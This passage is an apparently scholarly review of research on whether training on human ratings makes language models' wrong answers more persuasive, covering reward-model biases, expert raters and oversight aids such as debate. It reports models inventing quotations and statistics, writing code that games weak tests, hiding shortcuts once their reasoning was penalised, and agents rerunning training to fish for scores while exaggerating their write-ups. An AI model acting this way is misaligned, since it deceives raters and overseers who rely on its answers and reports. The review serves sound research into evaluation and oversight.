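To test directly whether training on ratings makes wrong answers more convincing, researchers need tasks with known answers, so that they can measure correctness and human approval separately before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this with a reading task and a programming task.

### Two tasks and three rewards

In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate examples (531 answers with arguments for reading, 2,148 solutions for programming), then used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

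- For reading, a task-specific reward model predicted how people had judged answers and arguments of this kind. Those people had no time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. No reward model was involved.

People then judged answers the models gave before and after this training, without knowing which version had written them. The 35 reading raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them. The 10 programming raters were students of computer science or electronic engineering, and had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who did badly in practice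 rounds, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued. Less carefully screened raters might have done worse.

Correctness barely changed under any of the rewards, but approval rose. The table gives the false positive rate for questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
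|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters can't explain these results. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming (p = .049, compared with .003 for each reading reward) because only ten people took part. Raters tried at least as hard with the trained models. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

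After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters may also have become less willing to accept right answers. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in the false positive rate should have raised overall approval by about 12 points, but approval rose by only six. This inference is rough because the two figures come from somewhat different sets of questions. The study also counted "not sure" as a rejection, so a rater who was unsure about a right answer was recorded as making an error.

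### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. The untrained version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version argued consistently for one answer and invented quotations that fitted its argument. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with a made-up quotation about a character's disguise, and a rater accepted that the passage "directly states" the point.

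In the paper's main example, the model was asked what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. It wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds. Before training, it supported this with a vague argument about publishers saving money. After training, it gave what looked like two quotations from the passage, with named researchers, dates and sums such as $16 billion a year for the US economy. A rater agreed with the answer, citing the statistics.

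Wen and colleagues say these statistics were fabricated and made the answer appear authoritative. Some may be real, because the first quotation closely matches the opening of the economics chapter in Peter Suber's book *Open Access* (2012). But even real statistics wouldn't have supported the answer, because a gain to the national economy isn't extra money for publishers. A rater could have noticed this without looking anything up. Like the meaningless equation in Eriksson's experiment, the figures seem to have helped the answer despite being irrelevant.

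Before training, the programming model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training they often passed all three to five. They were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer small, separate functions. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The untrained model's program had a clear structure, so the rater saw at once that it had missed a case. The rater couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests, and it passed them all.

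The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

### The reading model couldn't read the passage

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but LLaMA-2-7B, the reading model, can process at most 4,096 at a time. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the study's code and found that it cut each passage off even earlier during training, after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions, and its answer was no in 86 to 88% of cases.

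The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The original paper's summary of its training data also lists no passage among these inputs. So a reward model could score an argument on whether it sounded right, but it could not check whether a quotation was real.

Under these conditions, trying to find the right answer would have done little to improve the model's ratings. Chandna and colleagues found that the published version of the model, before reinforcement learning, chose option B 88.5% of the time. When they repeated the training, each model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. In effect, the models had learned to argue for a fixed letter instead of choosing between the answers.

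#### What happened with the full passage

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward and gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

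The passage clearly made a large difference. When the researchers kept the other changes but cut the passages and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. But better reading may not account for all of the 23-point gain. Llama 3.1 started at chance even with the full passage, which suggests it wasn't yet using abilities it already had. It also had to learn to finish its reasoning and answer within the length limit.

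The new instructions may also have helped. They described a system that marks whether each quotation matches the passage, and told the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match. Invented quotations were among the trained model's most effective tricks in the original study, and the new instructions would have made them much less rewarding.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the original effect is probably much inflated. They say reward hacking disappeared once they changed the model and the instructions, even with the passages still cut. However, they defined reward hacking as the reward rising while accuracy falls. In the original study, accuracy with the general reward fell only from about 52% to about 50%, and the main finding was that people accepted more wrong answers. A model whose accuracy stays at chance could still become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues didn't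 have people rate their models' answers, so they can't tell whether this happened.

#### What is left of the reading result

Wen and colleagues called their set-up a standard form of RLHF. When Chandna and colleagues raised these problems, Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, because real raters often can't check a long document either. That is a fair defence of a reward model that lacks some information, but it is less convincing here because the human raters had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The reply also doesn't explain why a developer would hide most of the document from the model that has to answer questions about it.

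One result from the original study helps separate these problems. The researchers also trained models on true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the other rewards. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure, because this training didn't reward good explanations. If the passages were cut in the same way, which seems likely, the model could still learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from how the options were worded. The larger obstacle may therefore have been a reward that didn't reliably favour right answers.

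The reading experiment is best understood as a test of an extreme case, in which the model mostly can't know the answer and the scorer can't check it. A model trained this way became much better at persuading people who had the passage but only three minutes to use it. This is evidence that a model that learns to persuade a scorer can also become more persuasive to people. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, and the one partial repeat with full information had the opposite result.

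### What the programming experiment tested

The programming model trained on a two-test reward, not on human ratings. The researchers chose this reward because raters in their pilot study relied on a few simple tests. It was a reasonable imitation of raters who check too little. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person and another, and 0.49 between people's judgements and true correctness.

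Those raters did check the code by running it, but they made the mistake of stopping after a few easy inputs. The result therefore supports a more general worry that training teaches models to exploit whatever a scorer fails to examine, and it has little to do with an expert persona. The trained model's programs were harder to read, not more fluent or polished, so raters had to depend on the same kind of tests that the model had learned to pass.

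This experiment had a truncation problem too, though a milder one. According to Chandna and colleagues, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input and lost their endings. Programs also couldn't exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The researchers didn't retrain a model without these limits, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Neither experiment varied credentials or tone. The trained models changed in several ways at once, including their consistency, the evidence they gave and the structure of their code. Researchers have to look at what reward models score highly to learn whether training rewards an expert manner itself.

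### What reward models learn to prefer

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested jargon, length, vagueness, list formatting and flattery separately. Flattery is a different fault from sounding expert, since it concerns the user's opinions. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of it, then rewrite the result to contain less. They compared these two versions so that any general effect of GPT-4o's rewriting applied to both.

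The paper illustrates jargon with two answers about exercise. The plain answer says exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight", while the technical one says it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Four open reward models scored 100 pairs of answers for each feature, such as jargon, and three people judged each pair.

| Feature added | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it |
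|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |

Reward models were roughly indifferent to jargon, choosing it slightly less than half the time. The human raters, who were crowdworkers answering for themselves on everyday questions, disliked it and chose it only about one time in five. Their preference fits Oppenheimer's finding that needlessly long words make a writer seem less intelligent. It also counts against the idea that technical language generally impresses lay raters, at least when they can compare it with a plain version of the same answer.

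Vagueness is more worrying. The reward models preferred vague answers, which touched on many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them, about 61% of the time. On a question about research into how computers ask for clarification, the vague answer had headings for data, methods, evaluation and future directions, but almost nothing under them. A reader might take this for a broad command of the field. The questions were mostly about language technology, so the researchers judged these pairs themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers. They disagreed with the reward models more than half the time, though non-experts might have been more forgiving of the vague answers.

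#### Where the taste for jargon comes from

A reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers with a feature that its raters dislike. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time, and when only one was formatted as a list, the list was chosen 65.5% of the time.

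Raters may have chosen answers with jargon because those answers were also more precise or more complete, but the reward model still learns to give the jargon some weight. When Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the jargon and little else, people clearly preferred the answers with less of it. In their experiment, the reward models' choices were positively correlated with the five features on average (0.36), while people's choices had a weak negative correlation with them (−0.12).

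Developers can reduce this kind of error without finding better raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the rejected answer was rewritten to be more jargon-heavy, longer or vaguer. Training on 500 examples of each cut the preference for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, for length from 60.1% to 45.2% and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. Scores on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%.

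The method works only if the developer knows which feature to target and which answer should score higher. It can also overcorrect. When the researchers applied it to lists, which people and reward models already favored at about the same rate, the reward models' preferences matched people's slightly less well. The method also can't correct the raters' own mistakes, such as those in the reading task.

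#### Stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models by keeping the answers unchanged. The researchers made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even for answers that had lost their original comparison with another answer. They were much worse at telling better answers from worse ones when the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score.

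The trained language models showed the same tendency. On a test of common-sense questions, models without preference training gave a range of confidence scores, while the preference-trained versions scored nearly all their answers near the top of the scale.

One of the paper's remedies retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Another adjusts the rewards during training. For one model, it reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on the common-sense test from about 17 points to 5. Neither method needs an answer key, which makes both inexpensive, but they therefore tie confidence to what raters preferred or reward models scored highly, not to what was correct. If raters reliably preferred a popular misconception, the model would learn to state it confidently.

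### Do AI judges trust authoritative sources?

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, so it matters whether these models defer to authority as well. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, provide indirect evidence. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person, and asked which version was right. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the models' answers shifted. If A is one of the two answers, the preference for its source is

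P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources).

Subtracting the second probability controls for any tendency a model already had to choose that answer. The researchers also presented each pair in both orders, because many models tend to choose whichever option comes first.

All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles made only a small difference. A model that has learned to favor institutions may therefore give little weight to "Dr" in front of a name, which is the kind of credential an answer can most easily claim.

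The models could switch to a less trusted source's information when it appeared more than once, even though repeating a claim adds no evidence. Schuster and colleagues reduced this repetition effect by up to 79.2% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources. People showed a similar tendency in the experiments on repeated trivia.

Preferring a civil registry to an anonymous account is reasonable, especially when there is nothing else to go on. These tests had no right answer, so they can't show that trusting institutions made the models less accurate. The models were also answering questions, not grading another model's answers. When a judge sees "according to the Civil Registry" in an answer, the citation itself may be invented. To test this, someone would have to add false attributions to wrong answers and see whether AI judges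 accept more of those answers.

Stronger models share some weaknesses with reward models when they grade answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and their judgments differed most from people's on length and vagueness. Newer models have since replaced all three, so current judges may be more or less biased.

### Two cases from commercial models

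Companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to trace a model's habits to its ratings. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported that Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, enough for second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta described as optimised for conversation. The version people could download was different, and it ranked around 32nd when Chatbot Arena added it.

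Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised for human preference. It also said that style and tone had been an important factor in the votes. The case suggests that a developer can gain a lot of approval by adjusting a model to suit voters. But Meta didn't explain how it made the adjustment, so we don't know whether it trained on ratings like those that Chatbot Arena collects. The votes also don't show which version was more accurate. And the experimental version was known for being chatty and used a lot of emojis, so it didn't sound much like an expert.

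Google described a different kind of failure in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in discussion therefore didn't mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

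The penalty changed what the model wrote without necessarily changing what it did. Raters who mark down expressions of doubt could have a similar effect, because the easiest way for a model to avoid lower ratings is to stop mentioning its doubts, even if it knows no more than before. However, this case isn't an example of raters rewarding an expert manner, since no person was rating expertise.

### When training on ratings improved accuracy

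*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* contains good evidence that preference training can make models more correct, though the results so far might suggest that it generally only makes them sound better. The paper compares Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B before and after standard training with a reward model that had learned from preference comparisons. This training did not include the paper's remedies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step.

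| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 54.8 | 73.9 | 57.9 | 58.0 |
| Science | 85.6 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| Common sense | 71.0 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Popular misconceptions | 41.7 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Counting objects | 54.0 | 63.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| Professional knowledge | 42.4 | 46.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 |

The researchers also ran the same tests with the models answering directly. Across both ways of answering, accuracy rose in 21 of 24 comparisons, with a median gain of 1.8 points. Many of the gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to produce so many in the same direction.

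These reward models and this kind of training also favoured stated confidence, so a flawed reward can still teach a model to be right more often. The simple model of expert-sounding answers predicts this when right answers start out with the higher average rating. But the tests weren't a hard case for raters, because someone comparing two solutions to a school mathematics problem can often see which one works. The preference data may also have included judgements by AI models.

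Llama gained 19 points in mathematics only when it showed its working. When it answered directly, its score on the same test fell from 12.2% to 11.0% after training. Training probably made it set out its reasoning more carefully rather than teaching it new mathematics. If people prefer answers that work through a problem properly, their ratings can improve accuracy by rewarding that habit.

The effect on calibration was mixed. According to the paper's text, ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but for Llama the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in nine of 12 comparisons. In mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 44 points to 26. The figures imply that the model's average stated confidence there was above 98% both before and after training, so the gap shrank because accuracy rose, and the model remained far too confident.

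## Do expert raters avoid the problem?

Developers could hire raters who know the subject. Experts may have the knowledge to check an answer, and they may be harder to impress with irrelevant technical detail, since neuroscience researchers didn't rate explanations higher for including it. But expertise could also do little more than make raters confident. To find out which is true, researchers need to have people with different amounts of training judge the same answers.

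### Doctors and lay people on the same answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians rated the accuracy of 150 medical answers from GPT-3, a now-obsolete model. They put 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group, where most ratings were "maybe" or "no". About 100 lay people then judged a selection without knowing who wrote each answer. They called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of answers from doctors.

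Lay people therefore accepted most of the answers that physicians doubted. The 87% isn't quite a false positive rate, because an answer rated "maybe" could still be right. We also can't tell from the study how many errors the physicians missed, since their ratings were the answer key.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared doctors at different stages of their careers. They used 70 real queries about medicines, nearly all from hospital doctors asking about a particular patient. ChatGPT 3.5 and the hospital's drug information service each answered every query. Three doctors then marked which answers contained a factual error.

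| Rater's experience | AI answers flagged | Human answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 of 70 (46%) | 4 of 70 (6%) |
| 4 years | 23 of 70 (33%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |
| 23 years | 39 of 70 (56%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

Krichevsky and colleagues conclude that error detection reflected expertise, but they had only one rater at each level of experience, so experience can't be separated from personal strictness. The most experienced doctor, a specialist in clinical pharmacology, flagged the most errors, but the doctor with one year of experience flagged more AI answers than the one with four. The specialist flagged seven more AI answers and eight more human answers than the least experienced doctor. The raters sometimes counted omissions as errors. There was also no independent answer key, so some of the flags may have been wrong.

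All three doctors preferred the human answer at least 97% of the time, although the AI answers were more than twice as long. They agreed much less about whether an answer contained an error. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.943 for their preferences and 0.486 for errors.

ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A doctor can spot these mistakes almost at once, but a lay reader would have to look up the names and might see no reason to.

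### Experts use surface cues too

The three doctors recognised at least 69 of the 70 AI answers as machine-written, so distrust of AI may have influenced their ratings. Shekar and colleagues found signs of such a bias. Physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI's answers as less accurate and less complete than those from doctors, while physicians who didn't know rated the two about the same. Because the two groups were made up of different people, knowing the source may not explain the whole difference.

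Length could influence experts as well. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated an AI answer of about 290 words as more accurate and far more comprehensive than a human answer of about 55 words. The longer answer may have deserved the higher ratings, but we can't tell from a single pair of answers.

Experts also don't check everything they could. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that specialists testing a system for scholarly questions overlooked invented citations. The researchers suspect that the specialists, though they knew their subject, didn't know models make up references and had little time to check the citations.

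### How often doctors agree

Expert knowledge can be used to grade more answers if experts write it down. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for good answers to health questions, and an AI model grades answers against them. Physicians also graded some of the answers, so researchers can see how often the model and the physicians agree.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement recorded whether an answer met a particular criterion, and in most cases two physicians judged the same answer and criterion. They split in 22.5% of cases. That may sound low, but physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would split in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 35% of cases. The physicians therefore avoided only about a third of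 the disagreement that chance would produce:

1 − 0.225/0.354 ≈ 0.36.

This is a rough version of *Cohen's kappa*, another measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two physicians who graded 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, had somewhat higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.512.

Most of the disagreement between physicians was specific to the case, and differences in how strict they were explained just 2.4% of the variation in judgements. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers might therefore get more consistent ratings by giving experts fuller information, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

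A model grader can agree with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 for agreement with physicians on HealthBench, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. This doesn't show that the model is right, because a grader that shared physicians' common mistakes would also score well.

#### Errors the scoring guide didn't anticipate

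A scoring guide can only cover what its writers thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests and had a model insert one clinical error into each. The scores often didn't change. In their main illustration, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored about the same as the safe version.

Grading guides worked best when they stated specific facts for the grader to check. In a separate test with machine-written guides, the right answer scored higher than a hard-to-detect wrong one 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Without the fact-checking criteria, that figure fell to 66%, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39% of pairs. Developers now also use such guides to score answers during training, so a model may never lose reward for an error that the guide doesn't cover.

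Farrow and colleagues had 12 clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, judge whether the inserted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers judged each of 117 pairs of answers, and they agreed on 81 (69%). Reviewers said "yes" 80% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 68%. One clinician's opinion of an error's importance was therefore a poor guide to another's, although most of the disagreement concerned four of the 13 types of error. The reviewers were judging how much the errors mattered, not whether they were errors.

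### Reviewing work at the frontier

Research is a harder test for expert raters, because the people who set a problem may be almost the only ones who can check the answer. Chandra and colleagues made checking easier by asking physicists for problems whose answers were hard to guess but easy to compare. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One such problem took a contributor about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before today's AI agents existed, other experts would have needed several days.

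The graders compared numbers rather than arguments. They found the errors in some contributors' solutions only because GPT-6 Astra's numbers didn't match, which prompted them to look again and consult the contributors. If a model and a contributor had made the same mistake, the grader would have marked the answer correct.

Weaker models made errors that Chandra and colleagues say an expert would have found obvious. For a problem in four-dimensional spacetime, two models used formulas from a relevant paper that hold only in five dimensions. A non-expert who found the formulas in the paper might take this as confirmation.

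#### Results that looked better than they were

Grading open-ended research takes more than comparing numbers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their results and originality, though the statements weren't directly untrue.

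The reviewers had to check every result and read the models' working transcripts, which showed that both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The reviewers excluded these gains. Sol's method also slowed training down, so they compared scores after equal training time. On that basis, it achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, down from a generous estimate of 35%. Finally, the reviewers had to know the existing research well enough to recognise ideas that the models had presented as new.

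#### Months of preparation and days of review

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. One paper was about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model normally receives. The researchers who wrote the two papers had spent months on these questions, and they reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

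The reviewers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In one case, the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". In the other, the reviewer thought the agent had hand-picked its main examples and chosen some of its methods after seeing results. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow. One complained that heavy hedging obscured what the agent had done, so careful-sounding language can also make work harder to check.

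These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers unambiguously poor. They also read the agents' logs and code and, unlike Epoch AI, found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, but listed the serious ones among many minor points. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Knowing which flaw is fatal may therefore be as valuable as finding it. Both papers were bad, though, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

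Ordinary conference reviewers have less time and are often less well matched to the paper. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. If NeurIPS had repeated the process, it would have rejected around half of the papers it accepted.

### Judging the answer and judging the reasoning

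People can agree that an answer is wrong without agreeing on what went wrong. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had 12 models solve mathematical word problems in 11 languages and used Claude Sonnet 5 to grade the solutions. Native speakers, one for each language, then reviewed 179 solutions. They said whether the final answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had identified an important detail and then dropped or misused it. A second native speaker of each language later judged the reasons again.

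| Comparison | κ on the final answer | κ on the reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader and first reviewers | 0.932 | 0.093 |
| First and second reviewers | not reported | 0.659 |
| AI grader with the reviewers' instructions, and second reviewers | not reported | 0.636 |

Two people agreed fairly well on the reasons, so the figure of 0.093 does not show that they were a matter of taste. Most of the problem came from the AI grader's original instructions, which defined the failure more broadly. On the cases behind the last row, the grader's agreement with the second reviewers was only 0.147 before it received their instructions. However, the reviewers all saw the same example of the failure, which may have led them to share a narrow interpretation.

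Everyone could also see the correct final answer, so the 0.932 measures how well they could compare an answer with a key. The doctors judging ChatGPT's advice on medicines had no key, which may be one reason they agreed much less about errors.

Beesetty traced some of the disagreement to a faulty question. The English version gave each dog "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The answer key listed 89% of the animals as having spots, while the translated text supported 11%, and every model failed the question in those languages. One reviewer worked out the cause by reading a model's reasoning; comparing final answers couldn't have revealed it.

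A matching answer doesn't prove the reasoning is sound either, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, points out. For research, reviewers have to judge the reasoning, and they may notice different things. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts reading the same papers on microbes and cancer generally named different but complementary limitations. The language models' lists overlapped much more. Adding a second expert may therefore uncover more flaws than adding a second model.

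### Finding and paying for the right expert

Judging an answer to a difficult professional question may not be easier than producing one, although people usually justify human ratings by saying that it is. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that the drug information service took 30 to 120 minutes to answer a query, and suggest that finding and correcting a chatbot's errors could sometimes take longer, though they didn't time this. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two AI-written research papers because each review took days.

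Developers can also lose information about errors that experts notice if they save only the experts' own ratings. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They gave a correct judgement more support than a planted error 77% of the time (chance is 50%), but they rarely changed their own ratings afterwards.

It is unclear how closely an expert's speciality has to match the question. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when judging cases in their own field. But they had to guess each physician's speciality from the cases that physician had graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect. In theoretical physics, the match seems to matter a lot, because experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer to solve the same problem.

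Someone also has to choose the experts. Chandra and colleagues invited physicists they knew, which works for people already in the field. A developer outside the field may have to rely on degrees, job titles and publications, and so faces Goldman's problem of a novice choosing between experts. Years of experience didn't reliably predict how many errors the three doctors flagged. Developers could instead test candidates on answers that contain known errors, but they would first need an expert to write a reliable answer key.

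## What helps a non-expert check the reasoning?

Developers who can't find enough experts can change what their non-expert raters see and do. The easiest changes remove misleading cues and add no work for the rater. Others help the rater examine an answer's content, and a few replace the rater's judgement with a test.

### Removing or discounting the cue

A developer can stop a credential or an AI label from influencing raters by not showing it. This takes almost no effort, but raters can often recognise the source from the text. When the three doctors compared ChatGPT's advice with a hospital's, they recognised nearly all of the AI answers. Hiding the source also doesn't remove credentials stated in the answer itself, such as "as an aerodynamicist".

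A second model could rewrite both answers in the same plain style before the rater sees them, which would remove differences in tone, vocabulary and layout. The specialist-sounding answer about the wing might become "the top of the wing is longer, so the air above has to go faster to arrive on time", and a rater might then ask why the air has to arrive on time.

But the second model could also delete the other answer's caveat that it couldn't give the size of the force. Honest hedges are informative, and in Sadi and colleagues' study, hedged answers were right less often than unhedged ones. The second model might also correct a mistake or add one, and the rater would then be judging something the first model didn't write.

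Statistical adjustment corrects the scores after voting, without changing the answers or votes. Chatbot Arena does this for length and formatting. The adjustment works only for cues that someone has thought to measure.

### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

A developer can also hide an AI's conclusion while showing the evidence behind it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

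The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore tested which parts of the AI's work would help people judge those 280 sentences.

Raters who saw only the search results and quotations averaged 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for raters with no help. They did better where the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, and overall they did not do significantly better.

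If each sentence had about the same number of ratings, 71.3% and 61.5% would average about 67%, not 69.3%, so the gain from evidence alone could be anywhere from four to six points.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 80 crowdworkers relied too much on a model's explanation when it was wrong. The paper warns against treating explanations as a substitute for reading the retrieved passages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

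Quotations can mislead too, because the AI chooses which ones to show. Jain and colleagues sorted their results by whether the verdict was right, but a wrong verdict can come with good quotations, so the experiment doesn't show how well raters handle misleading evidence.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool scored 82.7% across all the sentences without help. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate (p = .004). A developer would therefore need to keep testing whether the help still improves accuracy.

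Practice may also explain part of the study's best result. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the majority vote of evidence-assisted raters elsewhere gave 91.3% accuracy. The same method with unassisted raters gave 89.3% using ratings from the first round and 90.3% using ratings from the last.

### Hearing the other side

Debate can expose errors that a rater might miss when reading one confident answer. Two debaters argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than people do. They expected it to be harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, a debater opposing the longer-path theory of lift could point out that a paper aeroplane flies on flat wings, which a judge can confirm without knowing any aerodynamics. If the debaters are copies of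 the same model, they tend to sound equally expert, so the judge is less likely to choose between them by their manner.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the judge must rely on one source that may be misleading them. They recruited 19 people, mostly university debaters, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the story, but debaters could show them short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

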